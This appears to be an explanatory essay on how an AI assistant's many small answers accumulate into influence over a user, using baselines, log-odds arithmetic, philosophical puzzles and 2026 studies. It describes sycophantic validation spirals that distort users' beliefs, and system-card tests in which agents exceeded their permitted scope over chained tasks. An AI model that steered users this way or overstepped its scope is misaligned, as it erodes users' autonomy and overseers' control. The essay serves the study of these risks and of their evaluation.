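# How an AI system's many small answers add up to influence over one user or institution

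## What does it mean for small answers to add up to influence?

Most of what people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude is minor, and a single answer about a recipe or the wording of an email changes very little. But heavy users ask the same system thousands of such questions, and the answers together may influence them even if no single answer has a noticeable effect. Cumulative influence is the difference that a series of answers makes to a user's beliefs, preferences or actions, compared with some stated alternative.

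Suppose an office worker asks an assistant twenty small questions a day, such as what to cook with the leeks in the fridge, whether a message to a colleague sounds too sharp, which of two books to start, or whether a job advert deserves a second look. After a year she has had 7,300 answers, all of them polite, reasonably accurate and harmless. She now cooks differently, writes to her colleagues in another tone, has read books she had not heard of a year earlier, and is applying for a job outside her firm. The assistant caused some of this change, but it is hard to say how much.

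Her habits are no longer unusual. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which reports a December briefing by OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day. In a table from the same survey, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 16 percent of all adults and 23 percent of those aged 30 to 49, the office worker's age group, reported using chatbots "several times a day or more".

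People mostly use AI assistants for practical tasks. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten American adults look things up with a chatbot, and 38 percent of those with jobs use one for tasks at work. Good Morning America reports that, in the same survey, 20 percent use one for medical advice and 20 percent for diet and fitness. Only one adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that sorted more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.8 percent of messages, seeking information 24.4 percent and writing 23.9 percent, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent. OpenAI says that over the past year users have moved towards looking up people, places and products, and towards questions about money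 and health, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

Institutions ask small questions too. In a blog post quoted by CTV News, OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses. A purchasing department that asks several times a day which of two suppliers looks sounder is in much the same position as the office worker. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, suggest that repeated reliance on similar recommendations may reinforce one bias across many cases.

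### Influence compared with what?

The assistant's influence on the office worker is the difference between how she is in December and how she would have been that December without its answers. Comparing her with herself in January would also include changes that would have happened anyway. The hypothetical December is the baseline, and there is more than one candidate for it.

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose that in January she thought there was a 40 percent chance that she would be happier in another job, and that after 7,300 answers she thinks the chance is 70 percent. With nobody to ask, her estimate would have risen to 45 percent. If she had talked to a friend who was pleased to have changed jobs the year before, it would have risen to 75 percent. With another company's model, it would have risen to 68 percent.

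| Baseline | Where she would have ended | Influence of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 45% | +25 points |
| A friend's answers | 75% | −5 points |
| Another model's answers | 68% | +2 points |

Which total to use depends on the question. The first row is the one to use for learning how having an assistant affects people, and the last is the one for choosing between two products. The last row has a serious limitation, though. If all the models on the market lean the same way, the difference between any two of them stays near zero, however much they have all influenced their users.

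"No answer" is also hard to arrange. Zhao and colleagues had 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. They then asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. In 7.7 percent of the responses, people mentioned, unprompted, that they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from an AI. So taking the assistant away left these users with an uncontrolled mixture of the first two rows of the table.

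Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put the comparison into symbols. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. Write π for the assistant's policy, π₀ for the baseline policy and θₜ for the user's preferences at time t. The influence on preferences at that time is then

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] ),

where E is the average over the ways events might unfold and d is some measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran leave π₀ open on purpose. In some settings it might be minimal intervention, while in education the fair comparison may be a human tutor.

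The formula measures a distance, which has no sign, so the friend's −5 would appear as 5. The averaging comes before the comparison, so an assistant that was equally likely to push the office worker into a new job or to talk her out of one could register as having no influence. To get a total for the whole period, Kanwal and Tran add up Δ(t) across every step, so a shift counts for more the longer it lasts. The table above uses a simpler total, the gap on the last day.

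### What changes, and in what order

The job example tracked a belief, something the office worker takes to be true, such as that her salary is below the going rate. Answers can also influence her preferences, such as wanting shorter meetings or less meat, and her actions. Her actions can change without her beliefs or preferences changing, and the reverse is also possible. She may order the dish the assistant named without forming a new opinion about food, or become convinced that she is underpaid and do nothing about it. Even for beliefs, a yes-or-no measure is too crude. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues for recording the direction and size of a change as well as whether the user accepted the answer.

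Kanwal and Tran model beliefs and preferences as separate states that can affect each other. In their earlier research, students' educational preferences rested partly on mistaken folk theories, and correcting the mistakes changed what the students wanted. An assistant that only states facts can therefore change a preference that nobody asked it about.

The assistant's answers also change what the office worker asks next. In February she asks whether a message sounds too sharp, and the assistant replies that her colleague may feel overlooked. In March she asks how to tell whether colleagues feel overlooked. She chose that question freely, but she probably would not have thought of it alone. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn against treating each request as independent of what came before, or a repeated choice as proof of a settled preference. This effect also complicates every baseline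 in the table. Substituting the friend's answers into the record of her 7,300 questions would not give a valid comparison, because with only a friend to ask, she would have asked different questions and far fewer of them.

Her trajectory is the course of her beliefs, preferences and decisions over the year. Li and colleagues use a broader notion, the interaction trajectory, which also includes the exchanges themselves, their timing and the ways the system adapts. The chat history is an incomplete record of either, because it leaves out how she understood an answer, what her sister told her on the phone that evening, and whether her firm announced redundancies in June.

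Assistants can adapt to her in three ways, which Li and colleagues distinguish. Within one conversation, the system uses what she has already typed. With memory switched on, it stores information about her and retrieves it in later sessions. A developer can also retrain the model, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, but this does not necessarily happen after every chat. Personalisation means fitting answers to the particular user, often with the help of stored information. If she mentions in May that she hates confrontation, an answer in October about a sales job may take this into account. She may be glad of that, but a passing remark or a wrong guess about her can persist in the same way and affect advice on subjects where it is irrelevant.

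Such memory is becoming common. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes systems that increasingly recall users' preferences, past decisions and emotional states across conversations. OpenAI's "dots", the personal agents that Mediasat describes, run all the time, watch connected email and calendars, and flag changes without being asked. But memory is not the only factor. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that followed users over time, sustained exposure did more than personalisation to shape how competent, useful and close an AI system seemed to people. The type of personalisation did affect how much they disclosed and how open they were to advice.

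### Influence is not the same as harm

None of this shows that the assistant has done anything wrong. People ask for advice because they want it to change something, and a good doctor or teacher has a large cumulative influence measured against almost any baseline. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. Li and colleagues hold that a claim of harm has to name an adverse outcome and show how use of the system relates to it. If the office worker eats more vegetables and quarrels less with her colleagues, the assistant's total influence may be large and entirely welcome.

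A small total influence can also be bad. Suppose a user mentions a cough every few weeks, and each time the assistant suggests honey and rest. Compared with giving no answer, the assistant has almost no influence, since she would have done much the same anyway. Its influence looks much larger compared with that of a friend who would have taken her to a doctor in the second month. Kanwal and Tran similarly concede that the no-intervention baseline in their own framework helps limit manipulation but is a poor standard when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

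### The tool argument

The interest in adding up answers comes partly from an old argument about which kinds of AI are safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* summarises it, works out a route and shows it to the user but does not do the driving.

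The argument is roughly that a system is dangerous when it chooses actions to bring about some outcome. On this view, a system that only supplies information takes no actions of its own. Its outputs affect the world only through people, who can ignore them, so the system can bring about only what people decide, on reflection, to do.

Cumulative influence weakens the last step of the tool argument, which relies on the person to check the system's answers. She can check the first answer independently, but by the seven-thousandth, her beliefs, wants and questions are partly products of the earlier answers, so her judgment is no longer fully independent of the system. The tool argument needs only a minor qualification if the total influence is small, but if it can be large, we learn less than it seems from "it only supplies information" about what a system can bring about.

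Critics of the argument noticed this early on. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists among its objections the possibility that responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions, a harmful case of answers changing what users ask next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", accepts part of the objection. It grants that even a question-answering system can be seen as an agent that acts indirectly, because its answers inform the decisions of people who act. A system that aimed at accurate long-run predictions might have reason to make the world more predictable. For the office worker, that would mean an assistant that gets better at predicting her by narrowing her habits.

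In the current version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to remove the motive to choose predictions in order to make something happen, rather than honestly predict what will happen. They want to train a Predictor whose rewards never depend on what its answers lead to once people use them. Such a Predictor would be dangerous in their sense only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce this by accident. Their argument depends on assumptions about training, and they have not yet specified a complete algorithm for preparing the data.

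This is a serious answer to the worry that a system might exploit its accumulated influence, but it does much less about the influence itself. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Even if a Predictor had no stake in the office worker's life, its 7,300 truthful answers would still leave her in a different place than if it had given none. People disagree about whether this counts as steering when the system has no aim. How large the effect could be is a separate question, which depends on how the small steps combine.

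## How can harmless steps sum to a large change?

Changes in confidence are hard to add up as percentages. An answer that raises someone's confidence in a claim from 50 to 60 percent cannot raise it from 95 to 105, and it takes far more evidence to get from 98 to 99 percent than from 50 to 51. Statisticians therefore often use log-odds. The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. On this scale, 50 percent is 0, 95 percent is about 3, and the effects of independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

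Suppose the office worker starts the year thinking there is a 50 percent chance that her firm underpays her, and that her estimate would stay there without the AI system's answers. Over the year, 300 of the 7,300 answers she gets relate to pay. One about a job advert mentions a salary range, and another about her household budget assumes that she is due a rise. Each of these 300 answers shifts her log-odds by 0.01, which at the start is a quarter of a percentage point, too little for her to notice. The numbers are invented, but they show that the total change depends heavily on how the shifts combine.

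| How the 300 shifts combine | Total in log-odds | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|
| All in one direction, nothing fades | 3.0 | about 95% |
| Random directions, nothing fades | typically 0.17 up or down | about 54% or 46% |
| All in one direction, 98% of the accumulated shift survives each step | about 0.5 | about 62% |

The first total is 300 × 0.01. In the second row, most of the shifts cancel, and what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of answers, which gives √300 × 0.01, or about 0.17. In the third row, she loses 2 percent of the accumulated shift at every step. When the shift is close to 0.5, that loss is about 0.01, the same amount the next answer adds, so the total stops growing however many more questions she asks.

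Consistent direction and persistence therefore matter more than the size of one step. To reach a typical total of 3.0 with random directions, each answer would have to be about 17 times as strong. With the fading in the third row, where 98 percent of the shift survives each step, each answer would have to be six times as strong. If 99.9 percent survived, she would reach 93 percent with answers no stronger than before. Even if only 60 percent of the answers pushed her up and 40 percent pushed her down, she would end at about 65 percent if nothing faded.

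Simple addition also assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one model. If all 300 rest on the same salary survey, she has only one piece of evidence, but people may count it more than once. Li and colleagues point out that repeating an answer can change how credible it seems, and that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed.

There is some experimental evidence about single steps. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports that the amount of detail in an answer, or the confidence of its wording, can shift both what people believe and how strongly they believe it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral values. It also warns that even subtle effects can accumulate into large changes, though the experiment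 did not show this. Subtle effects accumulate this way only if they last and mostly push in the same direction. A chatbot built to persuade is more likely to push consistently in one direction than an assistant answering everyday questions.

### What a sum leaves out

The order of the answers doesn't change their sum, but it may change what the office worker does. Suppose she thinks there is a 49 percent chance that she would be happier in another job, and an advert she likes closes on Friday. She will apply if she puts the chance above 50 percent. She is due to get one encouraging answer (+0.1 in log-odds) and one discouraging answer (−0.1), one on Thursday and the other on the following Monday. If the encouraging answer comes first, she will be at about 51.5 percent on Friday and will apply, but if the discouraging one comes first, she will be at about 46.5 percent and will let the advert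 close.

| | Encouraging answer first | Discouraging answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 51.5%, so she applies | 46.5%, so she does not |
| Monday | Back to 49%, application already in | Back to 49%, advert closed |
| April | Gets an offer with a pay rise, accepts and resigns | No offer |
| June | Still 49%, and her old firm has filled her post | Still 49%, and at her old desk |

In both branches, the effects of the two answers on her belief sum to zero, so the assistant has no lasting influence on what she thinks compared with giving no answer. But with no answer, she would have stayed at 49 percent and let the advert go, so in the left-hand branch the assistant did influence her actions, because she changed employer.

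A shift of two and a half points changed what she did because it crossed a threshold, the 50 percent mark. The deadline then removed an option, and by June she could not undo her resignation. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on their total. If the assistant also adapts to her, an early answer can change the size and direction of the later ones.

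A step that the office worker can take back may still leave her worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses the philosopher John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice his son and can turn back at the foot of the mountain. Turning back is worse than never setting out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Similarly, the office worker could withdraw her application, but her manager may already have heard about it.

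Thresholds also make the effect of a weak answer very uneven across users. Suppose 1,000 workers have estimates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and each applies for a job if the estimate is above 50. An answer that raises estimates near the middle by a quarter of a point will move two or three workers past 50, and the rest will do nothing different. Philosophy, et cetera's *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) uses the same arithmetic in discussing the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If a shop orders more chickens only after every N purchases, one purchase has a 1/N chance of causing N deaths, so the expected effect is still one chicken. On average, then, it makes little difference whether a thousand nudges each do a little or a few of them do a lot, though it matters a great deal to the few workers whose decisions change.

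### Kahn, Quinn and Parfit

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn published an article on what he called the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), which quotes the article, describes a passenger line that served Ithaca, New York. The train was the only reliable way to get there in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line did not earn enough, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters. They had only ever chosen how to make the next trip, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep the line. In Kahn's notation, if a hundred consumers each choose x and the market responds with X = 100x, the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X.

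Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* adds that a series of free choices can also change people's tastes and permanently destroy the alternatives. As railways lost passengers, they found it harder to attract capital and competent managers, and the service got worse. Odum's *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) extended the idea to the loss of farmland, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades.

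Something similar could happen to the purchasing department that asks an assistant about suppliers. Each question a buyer asks the assistant is one fewer for the firm's own analyst. After two years the analyst has little to do, and when he retires the firm does not replace him, although the buyers might well have voted to keep the position. Kahn's case fits a single user less well, because the travellers could not easily coordinate, whereas the office worker could in principle review her own small decisions and change course. Kahn's argument also does not depend on anyone advising the travellers.

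*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) reduces the problem to one person, a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes the set-up in full. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Each week the man may try out different settings, then either stay where he was or move up by one and get $10,000. He may never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at every step he prefers to take the money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would return all of it to have the device turned off. His preferences form a loop, since he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

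So a series can turn out badly by a person's own standards even though each step looked sensible. Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Quinn thought the man should make a reasonable plan at the outset and keep to it unless he learns something new. White objects that this cannot explain what goes wrong for a man who never makes a plan and ends up at 1,000. He thinks we should judge the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to make, whether or not he made them. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue instead that the series can be irrational even if no single choice is, because a goal such as a fairly painless life is vague and no one step defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web and fails to finish it if he keeps surfing long enough, although no single extra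 second makes the difference.

The office worker differs from the self-torturer in several ways. The self-torturer chooses every step, knows that it belongs to a series, and can feel in advance what the higher settings are like. The office worker chooses to ask, but not what the answer will be or which way it leans, and she cannot experience in March what her life will be like in December. She can often go back, though, which the self-torturer cannot do under Quinn's rules. He also judges setting 1,000 by the standards he had at 0, while she may end the year content with a life she would have turned down in January. It is then unclear whether to judge the year by her January standards or her December ones, and Quinn's puzzle does not help answer that.

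In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which other people take the steps. Each of a thousand Harmless Torturers presses a button that turns a switch once on each of a thousand victims' machines. No single press makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses leave all the victims in severe pain. Parfit uses the case to argue against the view that imperceptible effects on others cannot make an act wrong. He thinks each torturer acts very wrongly, either because each adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people or because each joins a group that together causes great suffering.

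This case has too many agents to match one assistant and one user. Parfit's companion case, the Bad Old Days, is closer, because each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a single victim. Parfit says that one explanation of why this is wrong appeals to the total effect of what each torturer does. But both cases assume that every switch does harm and that the torturers know it, whereas the answers about pay might help the office worker.

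Parfit also asks whether an imperceptible step can make any difference. If pain could never become worse by an unnoticeable amount, then no single turn of the switch would make it worse, and it seems to follow that a thousand turns wouldn't either, which is absurd. He concludes that pain can change imperceptibly. Some philosophers go further and hold that a series of changes can make things worse even though none of them alters the value of the situation. *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms* calls this the "ex nihilo" claim. Cumulative influence does not depend on this controversial claim, since a shift of 0.01 is small but not zero.

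### Why the total may stay small

Quinn and Parfit stipulate that every step pushes in the same direction and that no effect wears off, but neither is guaranteed in everyday life. Li and colleagues worry about accumulation, but they also say that a later answer can correct an earlier mistake, and that the cycle in which people choose media that then change them does not always escalate.

Forgetting may greatly limit how much small shifts add up. If 98 percent of a shift survives each step, half of it is gone after about 34 steps. Old habits can have the same effect, as when the office worker has a busy month and goes back to the pasta she has always cooked. We can't work out the real rate of fading from an invented example, but chat logs offer one way to estimate it.

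She may also resist. Suppose she gets tired of hearing about pay, so that the second answer counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. All 300 answers would then move her only from 50 to about 52 percent. However, people cannot easily resist what they do not notice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised advice, found that fitting an AI's advice to participants' circumstances changed their decisions, but it detected no change in how they rated the AI. The ratings may have changed too little to detect, but they gave no clear warning that the advice had affected decisions.

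Other sources of advice can offset the effect of many small answers. Suppose the office worker has dinner once a month with her sister, who works in payroll and thinks the firm pays fairly. If each dinner is worth −0.2, twelve of them take 2.4 off the assistant's 3.0, and she ends the year at about 65 percent instead of 95. With the same dinners and no assistant, she would have ended at about 8 percent. The dinners keep the worker's belief closer to where it began, but they don't reduce the assistant's influence on it.

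Fading offers less protection once a belief leads to an act. Suppose the office worker will resign if she becomes 65 percent sure that her firm underpays her. With the numbers in the third row of the first table, she never resigns, because her confidence levels off at about 62 percent. If 60 percent is enough, she resigns after 83 answers. If she then stopped using the assistant, her confidence could drift back towards 50 percent, but she would no longer have the job.

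## Why does checking answers one at a time miss it?

Suppose the company behind the office worker's assistant uses a strict form of per-answer review, in which a reviewer reads every answer before she does. He judges each answer by itself, without seeing the earlier answers or what she does afterwards, and blocks any that would change her mind too much. Suppose also that he knows exactly how far each answer will shift her log-odds, which no real reviewer can know.

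The reviewer blocks every answer that would shift the user's log-odds by 0.02 or more. Each of the 300 answers about pay shifts them by 0.01, so he passes them all, and together they raise her confidence from 50 to 95 percent if the effects don't fade. If each answer had shifted them by 0.019, still under his limit, the total shift would have been 5.7 and she would have ended up more than 99 percent sure. In the worst case, a reviewer who passes everything below a threshold τ can pass k answers with a combined effect of almost kτ. The real total may be far lower if the effects fade or the answers push in different directions.

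He could lower the threshold, but to be certain that 300 answers will shift her by less than 0.5 in total, he would have to block any answer that would shift her by more than about 0.0017. That would rule out almost anything informative about pay, including the salary range in an advert she had asked about. If she asked ten times as many questions, the limit would have to be a tenth as large.

In practice, reviewers cannot measure effects this small. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experiment would need about 100,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the quarter-point shift from one answer. Reviewers therefore have to look for visible faults, such as false claims or dangerous instructions, and pass the answers that have none.

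### Slant across a series

Even a reviewer who could measure every effect would miss a slant in what the assistant mentions if they checked answers one at a time. Suppose the office worker often asks about job adverts. Other firms pay more, but hers has a better pension, and each answer has room for only one of these facts. On Tuesday the assistant mentions the pay. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong, and neither would someone looking for bias, since an even-handed adviser would also mention pay half the time.

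By the end of the year, 80 of the 100 answers she has received mentioned pay. An even-handed adviser choosing at random would mention it 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Eighty is six standard deviations above average, and chance alone would produce a count that high in less than one in a billion series of 100 answers. Yet the reviewer, checking each answer separately, could have correctly passed all 100.

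Pooling enough answers therefore reveals the slant. With an 80:20 split, the count will typically be three standard deviations from an even split after 25 answers. A 60:40 split takes 225 answers, and a 55:45 split takes 900. A reviewer who spot-checked 20 of the answers the office worker received would probably not notice a 60:40 slant, although it could still influence her across 300 answers.

A developer could get a bigger sample by pooling answers to many users, but this can hide a slant that depends on who is asking. Suppose the assistant mentions pay 80 percent of the time to people who already want to leave, and the pension 80 percent of the time to people who want to stay. If the groups are the same size, the pooled answers split evenly between the two. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, could produce this pattern. To detect the slant, the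 developer would have to group the answers by user, or at least by what users already believed.

An uneven count can be fair. If the gap in pay matters more to her than the pension, a good adviser would mention it more often. The count also doesn't show how the answers affected her. She may have taken in the point about pay the first time and ignored it the other 79, or she may have resigned because of it. Only a comparison with a baseline could show which happened.

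### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues call the general problem trajectory neglect, meaning that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. The idea builds on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 distinction between decisive AI risks, which come from a catastrophic event, and accumulative ones, which build up through many smaller harms. Kasirzadeh was writing about threats to humanity's survival. Li and colleagues apply the idea to people's and institutions' daily use of AI, and they do not claim that the harms are equally severe.

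They attribute the neglect to problems of salience, attribution and measurement. A dangerous answer is easier to notice because anyone can copy and inspect it, while a user's shrinking willingness to consider other views leaves no such record. Attribution is hard because users bring their own beliefs and circumstances. If someone becomes lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the loneliness, the person may be using it because they are lonely, or both. Measurement requires choosing an outcome, a time period and a baseline. An average can hide a group of users who are worse off, but searching through many small groups can turn up differences that are not real.

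These reasons explain why a cumulative harm would be hard to notice, but they are not evidence that one exists. Li and colleagues warn that repetition alone does not establish harm, and they cite studies of AI companions that found momentary reductions in loneliness after use over a week. But they reject the inference that if nobody found an unacceptable answer in a sample, the system is safe for sustained use. They would also reject it for a test with several exchanges if the graders had labelled only the last answer.

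Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that models can look well aligned in common tests and still do harm through "repeated small nudges" that influence beliefs and habits. Their examples include press reports of users who lost touch with reality over days or weeks, rarely because of one catastrophic reply. These cases show that a series of answers can matter more than any single answer in it, but they are far more extreme than a year of questions about leeks and emails.

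### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

One way to improve on per-answer review is to judge whole conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation might leave users with less accurate beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. They could rarely observe these outcomes, so they rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of distortion:

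- Reality distortion potential is the risk of distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's delusion.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude wrote.

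One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95 percent were within one level. That is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate". Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

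| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate varied widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The rate was also higher when users seemed vulnerable, were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

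Most of the office worker's questions would probably get the lowest rating on this scale. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild action distortion potential, and asking about dinner counts as none. If each of her 7,300 questions for the year were a separate conversation and she matched the average rates, about 155 would be rated mild for action distortion and one would be rated severe. This is only a rough illustration, because rates differ greatly between users and subjects.

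Reading whole conversations shows how they develop, which a reviewer of single answers cannot see. Where reality distortion potential was moderate or severe, it usually grew during the conversation as users asked for validation, got it from Claude, and built on it. For value judgments and actions, distortion potential more often stayed level, and users asking what to do tended to come back at each new decision. An overall score can hide such differences. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that conversations with nearly the same overall intensity of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn.

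User ratings were a poor warning signal. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's output in ways that went against their values, which many said they regretted. They remained above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the ratings applied to whole conversations. Even so, a developer who relied on complaints would probably miss many of these cases.

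Training on what people prefer may not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and used the model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

### What a single conversation cannot show

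Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation for privacy reasons. Forty mild conversations might come from forty people, or from one person who asked about her marriage every evening for six weeks, and the study would count both cases the same way. The researchers argue that repeated distortions compound because people who act on them end up in situations that reflect them. They did not test this, and they recommend that future work analyse several sessions together.

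The researchers also could not follow users after they closed the chat. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. These signs included users saying they regretted a message they had sent. The figures would not include someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude, so the researchers think the true rates are probably higher.

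The study had no baseline, so if a user left her partner after a long conversation with Claude, the transcript could not show whether she would have left anyway. Because the researchers were looking for distortion, a long series of accurate, balanced answers could also influence someone greatly and still get the lowest rating every time.

### The case for checking single answers

Reviewing answers one at a time has advantages. A developer can run the same prompts on every new model and compare the results within days. As Li and colleagues note, a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and to assign to a team. Review can also stop an answer before the user reads it, whereas a study of a year's use detects harm only after it has begun.

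Some answers are dangerous by themselves, and tests of responses do catch such failures. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' capabilities and safety tests, reported that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Finding this problem did not require following users for months. Anthropic said it had largely dealt with this and some child safety problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in the Claude app.

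Cost also explains why short-term measures dominate training. Anderson and colleagues point out that it is cheap to ask people which of two responses they prefer. Regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear, and companies rarely measure either. Li and colleagues would ask for less evidence about a tool built for one isolated task than about a personal adviser that people consult every day, so not every product would need long studies.

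### What developers tested in 2026

Developers have begun to test more than single answers. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both single-turn tests (one exchange) and multi-turn tests (several exchanges), including a new multi-turn set on election integrity. Multi-turn tests can catch a model that gives in after the fifth request, but they don't measure influence that builds up across the many separate conversations a user has in a year.

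OpenAI does test across conversations in some high-risk areas. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI said that mental health experts had helped it decide when to create safety summaries and how long ChatGPT should consider them. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI's internal tests across multiple conversations showed improvements of 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm.

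These tests measure whether the assistant recognises an acute danger that emerges gradually, not how months of ordinary answers change a user. A user who slowly loses friends, or who stops forming her own view of her colleagues, may never send a message that counts as a warning sign.

The same system card shows that a model's own behaviour can change over a series of tasks. OpenAI gave its dots agents a first task, then five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, often changing what they were allowed to do along the way without saying so. It flagged moderate violations of the agents' permitted scope in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks in between and in 19.7 percent with ten. In these samples, an agent did more than its task required, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks. The results don't directly measure influence on the user, but a test with only one task could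 not have found the increase.

Results also depend on where a chatbot is tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between chatbots tested through the API, the channel that software uses to send requests to a model, and the same chatbots tested in the chat interface that people use. It concluded that automated API tests are not enough to assess chatbots' effects in the real world. Li and colleagues likewise want developers to test the deployed product, including its memory settings and standing instructions, because these can change how the same model behaves from one session to the next.

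Researchers outside these companies have tried longer series with simulated users. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, put an invented persona through 30 sessions and compared the assistant's recommendations with what it had stored in memory. The researchers caution that a match does not show that the assistant used its memories appropriately to support the user. Li and colleagues say such tests have another limit, because simulated distress or dependence cannot establish that real people would become distressed or dependent.

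## How do recommendations and a user's preferences shape each other?

A recommender selects or ranks items for a user, such as news stories, videos or songs. Most recommenders use past clicks to decide what to show next. If the items change what the user likes, her clicks change too, and so do later recommendations. This feedback loop is easier to model in a recommender than in a chatbot, because the recommender only picks from a list and the user only clicks or doesn't.

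### One reader and one news app

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a single reader and a news app. Suppose the office worker uses such an app to read about remote work. Her opinion at step t is a number o(t) between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly in favour), and o(0) is her opinion at the start. At each step the app shows her one headline, whose position p(t) is either −1 or +1. Her next opinion is a weighted average:

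o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

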